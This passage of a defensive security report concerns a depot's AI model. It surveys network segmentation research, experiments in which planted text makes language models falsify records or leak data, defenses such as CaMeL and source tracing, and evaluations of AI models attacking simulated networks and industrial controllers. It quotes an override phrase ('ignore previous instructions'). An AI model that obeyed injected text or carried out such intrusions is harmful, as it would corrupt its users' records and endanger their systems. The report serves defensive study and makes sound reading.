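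This count treats every route as equally easy. *Measuring Ransomware Lateral Movement Susceptibility via Privilege-Weighted Adjacency Matrix Exponentiation* (Tyagi and Murugesan, 2025) gives each type of connection a probability of letting an intruder move on. In its examples, a remote desktop connection, which lets a person operate another computer, gets 0.9, and a database connection gets 0.2. Multiplying the probabilities along a route gives the chance that the route works. If several routes lead to the same machine, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1−p₁)(1−p₂)…, where p₁, p₂ and so on are the chances for each route. Averaging the results over all pairs of different machines gives the network's susceptibility to lateral movement within K steps. Including each starting machine in the average gives the "blast radius", the share of the network that an average attack would compromise.

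For the depot, this method distinguishes between designs that have the same S. The route from a portal machine to a stock-records machine has four steps, and the method treats the first as certain to succeed. If the other three steps all allow remote desktop connections, the probability of completing the route is 0.9³, or about 73%. If the two links to the assistant carry only database traffic, the probability is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.9, or about 4%. The managers can therefore greatly reduce the risk by restricting what each edge carries, without removing any edges.

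But the weights are the researchers' own judgments. Tyagi and Murugesan work for ColorTokens, which sells segmentation products, and their field evidence is a qualitative comparison of two services in one organization. They also give database traffic a low weight on the assumption that an intruder would need a further software flaw to turn data into control. That assumption is weaker when the receiving machine runs a language model, because text alone may change what the model does. The intruder would gain use of the model's tools, not full control of its machine, but in a stock-records system those tools may be all the intruder needs.

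The formula for combining routes also assumes that they succeed or fail independently. With five routes that each have a 20% chance of success, it gives 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If all five depend on the same stolen password, the true chance is 20%, because the password either works on all of them or on none. Tyagi and Murugesan acknowledge this and suggest using the probability of the most likely route as a lower bound.

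### Microsegmentation in two organizations

Microsegmentation divides a network down to individual machines or applications. *Towards a Zero-Trust Micro-segmentation Network Security Strategy* (Basta, Ikram and colleagues, 2021) compared networks before and after microsegmentation, using data from a university with 300 machines and a care organization with 238. It measured exposure, meaning how many connections and paths the network offers, and robustness, meaning how well the network resists an attacker with a particular target. It reported improvements of 60 to 90% in both.

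The researchers took the "after" networks from real firewall rules but assumed that, without microsegmentation, every machine could contact every other on any of 65,535 ports, the numbered channels that different services use. Against that baseline, the rules cut the university's permitted connections from 90,000 to 4,045 and the care organization's from 56,644 to 3,007, about 95% in each case. A network like the depot's, which already blocks 81% of pairs, would have less to gain.

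The number of machines that an intruder could eventually reach, counting paths of any length, fell much less, by 5.6% at the university and 27.3% at the care organization. About 94% of the university's pairs of machines therefore still had a path between them, although the average shortest path had grown from one step to just over two. Basta and colleagues attribute the university's smaller drop to its larger number of management services. These services, such as backup and the directory that checks logins, need connections to much of the network. An assistant that serves the whole depot would need similarly broad connections.

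To measure robustness, the researchers used a program that turned the firewall rules and the results of a vulnerability scan into an attack graph, which maps the sequences of steps that lead to a compromised machine. Only the university had scan results, so these findings come from one organization. The number of shortest attack paths fell from about 1.6 million to 3,455, and their average length doubled from five steps to ten. But the very shortest still took two steps, and 265 of the original 359 two-step paths remained.

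When the researchers combined the paths with the severity of the known software flaws, the average risk that an attacker would compromise a machine fell by only 20%. Segmentation had made the flaws harder to reach without fixing any of them. The headline range of 60 to 90% therefore leaves out the measures most closely related to whether an attacker eventually succeeds. One of the four researchers also worked for ditno, a microsegmentation vendor.

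Segmentation still helps by making flaws harder to reach. Basta and colleagues give the example of SMBGhost, a flaw in Windows file sharing that let attackers run their own programs on a victim's machine. If the rules allow only database queries to reach a database server, an attacker can't use SMBGhost against it. The rules provide this protection even before anyone discovers the flaw. Similar rules would block most attacks on the depot's crane controllers, which don't need to accept connections from the supplier portal.

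### What the graphs leave out

Every edge in Dube's graph runs in both directions. Suppose that warehouse automation sends sensor readings to the assistant by push-based transfer, which gives the assistant no way back in. Dube's graph would still contain a path from the supplier portal to the cranes. The directed graphs used by Basta and colleagues and by Tyagi and Murugesan would correctly show no such path. One-way links give less protection against harmful text, because a link that carries quotes to the assistant and returns nothing to the supplier can still deliver a prompt injection.

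**Misconfiguration.** A graph that analysts build from written rules is correct only if the firewalls enforce those rules. Testing real connections avoids this problem, but staff can test only the machines in their inventory, and Dube warns that inventories may omit temporary or unmanaged machines. An assistant that a small team set up in a day could easily be one of them. Dube's suggested procedure also tries only a few common ports, so it would record a link on any other port as blocked unless the machine answered a general test message.

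**Stolen credentials.** An intruder with a valid password can log in to the next machine without exploiting a flaw, so installing every software update would not help. *Enterprise Cyber Resiliency Against Lateral Movement* (Chen, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) therefore adds user accounts to the graph. In its model, an intruder can move between two machines if the same account has access to both. The defense is to split accounts, so that one person uses different accounts for different machines. The researchers tested this on records from a large company with 5,863 users and 4,474 machines, starting simulated attacks from five random machines. Separating 15% of the access rights, beginning with the most widely accessible machines, cut the share of machines within reach to nearly a third of its original value. This strategy also created more new accounts than the others they tried.

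An assistant with one account valid in all five zones would undo much of this work, because anyone who stole its password could use it from any machine the firewalls let through. If the assistant had a separate account for each zone, one stolen password would give access to only one zone.

**Unknown software flaws.** A longer attack path may be no harder if the same flaw works at each step. *k-Zero Day Safety* (Wang, Jajodia and colleagues, 2013) uses k for the number of distinct unknown flaws (zero-days) an attacker would need to reach a target. In its example, a firewall blocks outside connections to an inner server, so the attacker has to go through an outer one. Both servers run the same remote login service, so a single flaw in it is enough for both steps. If administrators let only certain addresses use the service on the outer server, the attacker needs a second flaw to get around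 that restriction, and k rises from one to two.

By this measure, five separate assistants are less independent than they look. If they all run the same model, wording that deceives one will probably deceive the others, so an attacker only has to get the same text into each zone. Prompt injection is also a known weakness, so a route through an assistant vulnerable to it adds two steps to the path but nothing to k.

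### Why a firewall lets a harmful document through

In all these models, an edge is either present or absent, or at most has a weight for the type of connection, and none of them represents the content of a message. This reflects how most firewalls work. *Guidelines on Firewalls and Firewall Policy* (Scarfone and Hoffman, 2009), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that a firewall compares characteristics of traffic, such as the sender's and receiver's addresses, the protocol and the port, with a policy and then allows or blocks the traffic. The microsegmentation firewalls that Basta and colleagues studied checked only characteristics of this kind.

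A firewall rule at the depot might allow the assistant to fetch documents from the supplier portal over one port. A correct quote and a quote with a false part number come from the same address, over the same port and in the same file format, so the firewall allows both. Blocking that traffic would also block the quotes the assistant needs to compare.

Scarfone and Hoffman observed in 2009 that firewalls had become less effective because threats had been moving from the lower layers of network traffic to the application layer, where programs exchange their messages. According to a NIST bulletin (2009), firewalls that inspect the application layer can require users to authenticate and log what specific users do, whereas a firewall that operates only at the lower layers usually can't tell users apart. Knowing which supplier sent a quote helps the depot investigate afterward and block that supplier,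 but it doesn't show that the part number is wrong, and the supplier may be an honest company with a stolen email account.

Filtering the text for suspicious phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions", would not stop every attack. David C advises caution about such filters because an attacker can always reword an instruction. A filter of this kind would also miss a false part number, which contains no instruction.

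The same gap exists when an assistant sends information out. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi and colleagues, 2026) points out that controlling connections can stop an agent from reaching an unapproved destination, but not from sending too much information to an approved one. The depot's assistant may need to ask a supplier about a delivery date, and a firewall that permits the question will also permit an added sentence about which unit needs the part and when that unit sails.

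Tran and colleagues still want the network to enforce the limits, because a manipulated agent cannot be trusted to enforce them itself. They propose running a separate program, called a sidecar, beside each agent. It would intercept every message and tool call, then allow, redact or block it, or ask the user. Fixed rules would decide the clear cases. In other cases, the decision would depend on the sender, the recipient, the type of information, whom it is about and the terms on which it is shared. For example, the sidecar might let a message to a supplier include a part number and quantity but remove a sailing date.

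Tran and colleagues present their design as a starting point for research and report no test results. Its fixed rules could check the fields of an order form, but in free text the sidecar first has to identify "before the ship leaves on Friday" as a sailing date. They would let approved models evaluate such cases, but hostile text could mislead those models too.

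## Experiments on attacks through the documents a model reads

Researchers measure how often hostile text misleads a language model by giving the model an ordinary task, planting the text in something it will read and checking its output. The results vary widely with the model, the attacker's goal and the number of tries. The experiment closest to the depot's situation dates from November 2026 and used suppliers' quotes, maintenance notes and shipping papers.

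### The Purdue study

In *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), Watson, Bücheler and Richards of Purdue University gave five models six tasks, each of which involved turning industrial paperwork into structured records that other software could use. Each model wrote one source document per task from a template, and the researchers edited the 30 documents by hand to make them realistic.

The researchers then added a false instruction by one of two routes. They either hid it at a random point in the document, as a dishonest supplier could, or put it at the end of the prompt, which in practice would require tampering with the request on its way to the model. They used five kinds of instruction:

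- override: ignore part of the task and do something else
- suppress: leave out information that belongs in the record
- falsify: replace a true value with a false one
- schema break: use a different format from the required one
- exfiltrate: reveal information that the record should not contain

Each model processed every document once without an attack, which gave 150 baseline runs. Of the 3,000 trials with an attack, 1,953 (65.1%) succeeded. The success rate was 57.0% for instructions hidden in a document and 73.2% for those at the end of the prompt. The researchers suggest that models may give more weight to what they read last, but did not test this. The success rate varied only modestly by task.

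| Task | What the model read | What it wrote | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product records | Industrial datasheet | Standardized product record | 70.4% |
| Quality control | Inspector's notes and a list of defect codes | Inspection report | 70.4% |
| Hazard classification | Supplier's safety data sheet | Hazard summary | 64.0% |
| Predictive maintenance | Sensor logs and technicians' notes | Work order | 64.0% |
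| Procurement | Vendors' answers to a request for quotes | Structured record of each offer | 62.8% |
| Customs | Shipping manifest | Tariff codes and restricted-substance flags | 59.0% |

The choice of model mattered far more. Attacks succeeded 10.7% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and 55.8% against OpenAI's GPT-4o. The rates were higher for the three small open models, which anyone can download and run, at 83.8% (Mistral-7B), 85.5% (Llama 3.1 8B) and 89.7% (Qwen2.5 7B). These three raise the average from about 33% for Claude and GPT-4o alone to 65.1% across all five, so the overall figure mostly reflects which models the researchers chose.

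### Why falsified facts succeeded most often

Falsification was the most successful kind of attack in all six tasks, with success rates from 74% in procurement to 97% in predictive maintenance. It worked in every trial against GPT-4o and in 45% of trials against Claude. None of the other four kinds worked in more than 5% of trials against Claude.

Watson and colleagues offer a possible explanation. An override is an open instruction to disobey the user, which developers train models to refuse. A falsification looks like a correction, such as a note that the price above is out of date and the record should show a different one. Honest suppliers also send such notes, so a model that ignored them all would produce inaccurate records.

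The model's own detection of suspicious instructions helped in some cases. In one procurement run, Claude found an instruction to change the quoted price to one cent, but recorded the real price of $11,040 and added a warning. However, one cent is an obviously wrong price for that order, and a part number with one wrong digit would look much less suspicious. In another run, Claude added a warning that a document contained a confidential reference number, but the warning included the number.

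The study's synthetic documents may be simpler than real ones. A program scored the attacks by searching each output for marker text, so an attack might have counted as successful even if the model only quoted the marker in a warning. The researchers did not check whether the records were otherwise correct. The models had no tools, so the results don't show how often an agent would then place a bad order.

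The paper also contains two inconsistencies. It describes three versions of each false instruction, but its total of 3,000 trials matches only two. It also calls its Claude model "Claude 4.6 Sonnet" in the list of models and "Claude Sonnet 5" in the results. The 10.7% could belong to either model, and Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 resists prompt injection better. The other four models date from 2024 or earlier, so the study provides little evidence of how the best models of late 2026 would behave.

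### Tests of newer models with tools

The largest public test was a contest on a platform run by the security company Gray Swan, supported by AI developers and government institutes in the UK and the US. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker controls the text of a marketing email and tries to use it to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit it from its summary. An attack usually counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of it.

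Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, advantages that real attackers usually lack. The researchers therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

With repeated tries, contestants succeeded even against Opus 4.5, in 13 of 37 scenarios. The attacks that worked on it succeeded 44 to 81% of the time against the other models. A depot that runs a weaker model should therefore expect attacks developed against a stronger one.

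Developers have since reported large improvements. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of indirect injections in the company's automated tests, up from 96.23%, which cuts the attacker's success rate from 3.77% to 0.21%. OpenAI also dropped two older injection tests because recent models scored nearly perfectly on them.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July and published test results in its *System Card* (2026). The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time in a Gray Swan benchmark, compared with 5.5% for the previous model. No attack succeeded in 129 further scenarios with an agent that operates a web browser. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, the benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, and a single attempt succeeded 0.2%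 of the time, so having 15 attempts made an attacker about ten times as likely to succeed. Anthropic calls another of its models, Mythos 5.1, its most robust to date on an outside benchmark for indirect injection.

Other researchers have measured much higher rates. *INFUSE* (2026), a 40-task benchmark from October, found that attackers compromised 19.6% of runs on average, as judged by a language model, or 15.4% by a simpler automatic check. The average includes some old models, such as Claude 3 Haiku. Newer or more capable models were not consistently safer. By the language model's judgments, attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time against GPT-5, 12.6% against the later GPT-5.4 and 8.4% against the small GPT-5-Nano.

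An attack's success also depends on how it reaches the model. In *LivePI*, a benchmark from May 2026, attacks by email succeeded between 2.0% and 20.0% of the time, depending on the model, while attacks through a group chat succeeded against every model. *LivePI* attributes this at least partly to how the agent handles chat messages. The depot's assistant might therefore ignore an instruction in an emailed quote but follow the same instruction in a staff chat channel.

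These rates come from different attacks, models and scoring rules, so they can't be combined into one figure. It seems clear that the best models of late 2026 resist almost all of the hidden instructions their developers test them on. However, most of these tests measure whether an agent can be made to do something its user did not ask for. An agent that orders the wrong pump because of a false part number is still carrying out its user's request, so a good score on these tests is weak evidence that an agent would avoid this kind of error.

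### Filters and training

OpenAI attributes Astra's improvement to adversarial training, in which an automated attacker writes injections and the company trains the model to resist them while still completing the legitimate task. The protection applies to every document the model reads, at no extra cost to the depot. But OpenAI measured it with attacks from the same automated program it uses in training, so an attacker with a different approach might do better.

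The depot could add a filter for suspicious text to any model, including one it can't retrain. Attackers can evade a word filter by rewording an instruction, and Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out that they can also change its characters or language. Attackers who adapt to a filter often get past it, and Dziemian and colleagues note that such attackers have beaten defenses reported to stop every attack.

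A simpler option is to put labels around untrusted text. One labeling method, called spotlighting, made attacks succeed much less often in its inventors' own tests. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) tested it on a maintenance agent built on the open model Qwen3-14B, using planted text that tried to change how urgently the agent scheduled repairs. The attacks succeeded 39% of the time both with and without the labels. The experiment used only one mid-sized model, and a model trained to respect such labels might behave differently.

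### CaMeL, a defense by design

Researchers at Google DeepMind took another approach in 2025 with CaMeL, which assumes that hostile text will sometimes fool a model and limits what can happen next. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that it combines two older ideas. One is to use two language models, a privileged model that plans and a quarantined model that reads. The other is to attach a tag to each piece of data that controls how the system may use it. At the depot, it would work as follows:

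1. The clerk asks for the cheapest quote for a fuel pump and a draft order. The planning model sees this request and a description of the available tools, but none of the documents.
2. The planning model writes a short program that fetches the quotes, extracts the part number and price from each, picks the lowest price and drafts an order.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. When it needs a value from a supplier's prose, it passes the text to the reading model, which has no tools and can only return an answer.
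4. The interpreter tags the answer with its source. Anything it calculates from that answer carries the tag too.
5. Before each use of a tool, a policy written in ordinary code checks the tool, the values and their tags, and then allows or refuses the call.

Suppose a price quote contains an instruction to email the stock list to an outside address. The reading model might follow the instruction, but it has no email tool. The planning model never receives the instruction, and the program has no step that sends email. The quote can still influence which branch of the program runs, since the program should choose the lower price, but it can't add a branch.

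Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* on a version of AgentDojo, a standard benchmark with 97 tasks such as handling email and making bank payments. They turned off the policy checks in step 5 to measure the effect of the fixed plan alone. The average attack success rate across five models fell from 12.9% to 0.2%. Most of the drop came from two older models, GPT-4.1 (36.1% to 0.5%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (24.6% to 0.4%). With Claude Fable 5, the rate fell from 1.5% to zero. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, though the researchers warn that this may only reflect which attacks the benchmark contains.

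All the attacks that still worked exploited the handover between agents. The researchers had split each task among several agents, each with its own CaMeL. One agent would read a web page and include part of it in its request to the next agent, whose planning model treated the whole request as trusted. The same could happen if the depot used one agent to read quotes and another to place orders. No attack succeeded once the researchers changed the interpreter so that agents had to pass outside data through a separate channel, which the next planning model could not read.

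On a benchmark of 112 industrial tasks, CaMeL's protections reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. The separate channel lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. CaMeL completes fewer tasks partly because the planning model has to write its program before it sees any data. For example, if a supplier answers a request for quotes with a question, the program may have no step for replying.

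The policy checks reduce task completion more. CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks in its original evaluation, according to Arunkumar and colleagues. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran it on the benchmark's banking tasks with two newer models. With the checks on, it blocked every attack in the runs that finished, but each model completed only 18 of 48 task runs, about half as many as with the checks off. Many tasks, such as the depot's task of ordering from a supplier's quote, require the agent to act on outside information, which a strict policy forbids.

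CaMeL also relies on the user's first request being free of untrusted text, an assumption that *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists among the system's gaps. If a clerk pasted a supplier's email into that request, the planning model would read the supplier's words.

### False facts without an instruction

Garby and colleagues also built their own agent, which tracks the source of each piece of data under rules they have proved correct. It failed in two of 1,296 attacked runs. Both times, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The data tracking worked as designed, because the user had told the agent to trust the file. CaMeL's developers had met the same case and classed it as outside what their design was meant to stop.

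A model may act on a document even after rating its credibility as low, so asking the model for that rating is not enough protection. *Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 196 false notices, of which 117 concerned logistics matters such as changed schedules, locations or procedures, and 79 resembled payment and password scams. Five models rated each notice's credibility from 1 to 7, and a simulated user then asked them to act on it. When a model had rated a notice 3 or lower, it still took the harmful action in 27 to 99% of cases, depending on the model.

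Gemini 3.6 Flash, the only one of the five models that was not open, was the most resistant, acting on 29% of the false notices. A warning about misinformation cut this to 7%, but also cut its correct responses to genuine notices from 89% to 48%. An assistant this cautious would leave the depot's clerks to do much of the work themselves. When the researchers skipped the credibility question and gave no warning, Gemini acted on 48% of the false notices, so asking it for a rating had been enough to make it more careful.

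In *ConfGuard*, Arunkumar and colleagues attacked a maintenance agent in two ways, compared two checks and found that they catch different falsehoods. The agent read sensor data from simulated jet engines, looked up repair procedures and issued work orders. One check traced whether a value in a work order came from a retrieved document. The other compared the agent's decision, and the prediction behind it, with what is physically possible. For example, an engine's remaining life can't go up, and it can't fall by more than one flight cycle for each cycle flown.

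| Check | Planted text that changes the part, technician or service date | Altered sensor readings |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive prompt only | 18% | 54% |
| Prompt and source tracing | 0% | 54% |
| Prompt and physical limits | 16% | 12% |
| All three | 0% | 12% |

The percentages are the share of attacks that succeeded. Source tracing could not catch the altered readings because they came from the proper sensors. The physical limits did not cover part numbers. Source tracing stopped every false part number by sending the work order to a person whenever the number came from a retrieved document. In the test, this delayed none of the clean work orders. At the depot, however, the assistant is supposed to take part numbers from notes and quotes, so the same rule would delay legitimate orders too.

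The false part number in the fuel pump quote would get past most of these defenses, not only filters. Training against injected instructions would not help much, since the model would be doing what the clerk asked. CaMeL's fixed plan would keep the quote from adding a step, but the reading model would still return the false number and the program would copy it into the order. A CaMeL policy could block any part number that came only from a supplier, but it would also block correct numbers that nobody had confirmed.

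The depot therefore still needs its second source, the manufacturer's catalog. Watson and colleagues similarly recommend, based on their results on falsification, that document systems cross-check several sources so that one false entry doesn't spread through later reports. The policy could then accept a number that appears in both the quote and the catalog.

The second source has to be one the attacker can't influence. If the depot's catalog were a copy that suppliers could update through the portal, the same supplier could change both entries. *ConfGuard* had a similar problem, because its physical check compared each new prediction with the engine's recent history. In simulations, an attacker who gradually shifted the sensor readings also shifted that history, and caused false alarms in 64% of the readings from healthy engines. Stricter alarm settings slowed the attack but didn't stop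 it.

Ordinary software should compare the quote with the catalog, because if the assistant did it, a sentence in the quote could cause the model to treat the catalog as out of date. The catalog will sometimes be out of date, since manufacturers replace parts. When the two differ, the software should hold the order until someone has called the manufacturer on a phone number that did not come from the quote.

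## Experiments on attackers inside flat, segmented and hardened networks

Checking part numbers against a catalog protects the depot from a false quote, but not from an intruder who already controls one of its machines and could edit the catalog. Network segmentation is the usual defense against that intruder. Testers measure how well it works by having people, and more recently language models, attack a network from the inside, mostly on simulated networks called cyber ranges.

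### The same network with different rules

The most direct test keeps the same machines and changes only which of them may communicate. Ankrah (2026) did this for the SANS Institute, a security training organization, in *Implementing Micro-Segmentation in a Legacy Enterprise Lab Network*. The lab network imitated an older company's Windows systems, with a directory that checks logins, file storage, a web server and a database.

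Ankrah tested three sets of rules. The first left the network flat, so machines could contact each other freely. The second allowed only the connections that the services need, such as the web server's queries to the database. The third and strictest also took account of who was connecting and limited the paths that administrators use to manage other machines. Segmentation substantially reduced what an intruder could reach and helped contain unauthorized attempts sooner. Ankrah judged the effect on web and file traffic manageable.

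This study measures reachability by counting permitted connections, reachable machines and the steps between them, as the graph models do. It is therefore good evidence that firewalls can enforce such rules on older systems, but weaker evidence of how a determined attacker would fare. Its containment time also starts when someone observes an unauthorized attempt, so it excludes any time the intruder spent unnoticed.

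Bishop Fox's *Efficacy of Micro-Segmentation* (2020) describes an older experiment that timed the attackers. Illumio, which sells segmentation software, hired Bishop Fox, a security testing company, to attack networks that Illumio had built. The four main networks had about 100 machines each, like the depot. The testers started from a machine open to the internet and had to find a database of invented personal details. They did not know the rules in force, and Illumio rebuilt the network with new addresses after each round.

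| Network | Main rule | Hours to reach the data | Services found | Blocked connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | Any machine may contact any other | 0.5 | 293 | 0 |
| Separate environments | Live systems and development systems may not contact each other | 1.5 | 219 | 16,902 |
| Separate applications | Machines may contact only those that serve the same application in the same environment | 2.25 | 173 | 64,033 |
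| Separate tiers | Within each application, web, processing and database machines may contact each other only over specified links | 4.75 | 130 | 181,772 |

The testers got the data every time, but they took 9.5 times as long in the most segmented network as in the flat one. Bishop Fox described this as 950% more time, but it is 850% more. It also wrote that the number of services the testers could find fell by 44%, but 44% is the share that remained, so the number fell by 56%.

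The testers always succeeded because every set of rules left a route for administrators and every machine accepted the same login. The login was shared deliberately so that the test would measure segmentation rather than the testers' skill at finding passwords. In a network with separate passwords, an intruder might take much longer or never reach the data. Giving the depot's assistant one account for all five zones would create the same kind of shared login.

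Bishop Fox repeated the test of separate applications on larger networks. The testers took 8.5 times as long with 500 machines as they had in the flat network, and 22 times as long with 1,000. But the only flat network Bishop Fox tested had 100 machines, so some of the increase may come from having more machines to search. With applications separated in both networks, the testers took 4.9 times as long with 1,000 machines as with 100.

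Each recorded time comes from a single attack by one team, which may have become faster with practice, and the machines ran no real applications. The experiment is therefore better evidence that segmentation slows an intruder than of how much.

The blocked connections may be as useful to the depot as the extra hours. An intruder searching for a way through a segmented network attempts many connections that the rules forbid, and security staff can see these attempts in the logs. Illumio's software blocked 97% of the connections it recorded under the strictest rules, about 0.5% when it separated only the applications, and none in the flat network. The testers' search of the flat network therefore left no blocked connections in the logs. A false quote sent to the depot's assistant would leave none either, because the firewall permits that connection.

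### Language models in simulated company networks

Language models can now do some of the work of Bishop Fox's expert testers at far lower cost. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, measures how well they can do it without human help. AISI has experts build ranges in which a model is given initial access to a network and must complete a sequence of steps to reach its goal. These ranges have generally lacked active defenders, defensive tools and penalties for setting off alerts.

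AISI's earlier ranges contained a weak path for the model to find. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it in April 2026, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's end-to-end simulations. Completing such a range shows that a model can carry out a long attack, but not that a carefully built network contains a path for it to follow.

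AISI built a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the range as a company network whose designers analyzed the likely threats, submitted the design to a security review and planted no route for an attacker. The work took five months, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

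GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. One GPT-6.2 Astra run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

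The model's success in all 12 runs was not luck, since a model that succeeded three times in four would succeed in all 12 only about 3% of the time. But every run used the same network, so the results can't show what share of well-defended networks the model would defeat.

According to Constantin, AISI also saw new behavior in its ranges. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools instead of only using known ones. Defenders who rely on recognizing familiar attack tools would have more trouble with such an attacker. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected the range to "hold for a lot longer".

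The test conditions favored the attacker. AISI had no active defenders on the network, so the models could experiment for hours. A setup error also gave them an unintended foothold inside the network. The results are therefore better evidence of what a model can do after it gets in than of how easily it could break in. Segmentation is meant to handle intruders who are already inside, although an unintended foothold can also put an intruder past a boundary that would have caused delay.

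AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what the public versions would do. Such safeguards protect the depot only while attackers lack a comparable model without them. Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its restrictions. In its 2025 tests, AISI found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading ones in cyber skills. It later measured narrower gaps, but cautions that none of these measurements predict whether open-weight models will match the recent jumps in those skills, which began with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

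AISI compared three models on one network, which is the main limitation for a depot deciding how to divide its own. The comparison shows that the models have improved, but a success rate of 100% can't show which of the network's defenses slowed them down and which made no difference. Comparing Zero Energy with The Last Ones would not help, because the two ranges differ in much more than their internal boundaries.

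### Hardened products and hardened networks

The security company Irregular, which worked with OpenAI to evaluate GPT-6 Astra, concluded in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". This seems to contradict AISI's evaluation, in which the model defeated Zero Energy in every completed run.

In Irregular's FrontierCyber tests, the model attacks real, current software and hardware products. It gets a specific objective, such as running its own code on the target, and may have to discover an unknown flaw to achieve it. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra solved 63% of the challenges that Irregular had rated easy in advance, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. Neither model solved any in the top group, "Elite".

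A company network contains many products, connected by accounts, settings and permissions. An attacker may not need to defeat the strongest product if an administrator has left a password in a file or given a program too much access. If a network had 20 independent possible openings and a model had a 10% chance of success with each, the chance that at least one would work would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. A model that usually fails against a single strong product could therefore often succeed against a network of them.

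Irregular's results support this explanation. Irregular also tested GPT-6 Astra in 10 long scenarios where it had to plan and carry out an attack in several stages, which is closer to what AISI tests. The model succeeded in 59% of attempts on average, and at least once in 9 of the 10 scenarios.

The two organizations may also have different standards for a hardened target. Irregular does not define "fully hardened", while Zero Energy followed many, but not necessarily all, of the best practices for cyber defense. The depot's managers should therefore not treat a product's success in tests as proof that the network around it is safe.

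In work by Irregular, GPT-6 Astra found a previously unknown flaw in the latest release of a widely used open-source database. An attacker who could reach a vulnerable server over the network could use the flaw to run commands on it. A firewall rule that allows only database traffic would not necessarily prevent this, because the attack might use the same connection as ordinary queries.

Tyagi and Murugesan give an intruder a 0.2 chance of moving on over a database connection, which is too low for an attacker who has such a flaw. If the chance were 0.9 for each of the two database links to the depot's assistant, as it is for a remote desktop connection, an intruder's chance of getting from the supplier portal to the stock records would rise from about 4% to 73%. Irregular is disclosing the flaws to the parties responsible, so this one should eventually be fixed. But a model that found several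 unknown flaws in one evaluation will probably find more, so the managers can't assume that a narrow connection is safe.

### From network access to physical equipment

An intruder who reaches warehouse automation still has to make the equipment do something harmful. AISI's company networks do not test this step, though AISI has a separate range, Cooling Tower, for attacks on industrial control systems. *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested the step on real programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the small computers that run equipment at level 1 of the Purdue model.

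The researchers connected each of four commercial controllers to each of four simulated physical processes, which made 16 combinations. They ran 240 trials with agents from five families of language models. Each agent could already reach the controller over the network and had a description of the process and a harmful goal, but it did not know how to communicate with the controller or which of the controller's values affected the process.

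An agent succeeded only if the harmful condition lasted for a set time. This is stricter than checking whether the controller accepted a command, because the controller's program may overwrite a changed value or correct its effects. Scoring applied fixed rules to independent records of the process, so an agent could not pass by claiming success.

The agents succeeded in 75 trials (31.3%), including at least one in each of the 16 combinations. The trials took 118 hours in total, an average of about half an hour each.

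In 98 of the failed trials, the agent never obtained a valid reading from the controller. In another 62, it changed a value that affected the process but could not sustain the harmful condition. Only five failed between these stages, so an agent that could read from a controller could nearly always change something relevant. Unfamiliar controllers gave some protection, but an attacker could reduce it by learning the site's equipment in advance.

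The agents also did better when they could see more of the process. After changing a relevant value, they succeeded 44.2% of the time with limited information and 64.0% with more. Sensor readings are therefore useful to an attacker as well as to a maintenance planner. If the depot's assistant stored readings from the warehouse, an intruder with access to the assistant could use them to check whether an attack was working. Push-based transfer would block the intruder's commands but still let the readings out.

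Zhou and colleagues used simplified simulations of the physical processes and did not test how an attacker would get access to the controller's network. The 31.3% is therefore an estimate of what might happen after segmentation has failed, not the risk to a segmented warehouse. It also can't be combined with the Zero Energy results to estimate the chance that a whole attack would succeed, because the models and networks were different. The depot should keep its controllers unreachable from the office and the assistant, because an agent must connect to a controller to begin this kind of attack.

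### Whether anyone responds in time

Where a route to the target remains, segmentation can only delay an attacker. Suppose the attacker needs time A to reach the target, while the defenders need time D to detect the attack and time R to stop it. The defenders succeed only if

D + R < A

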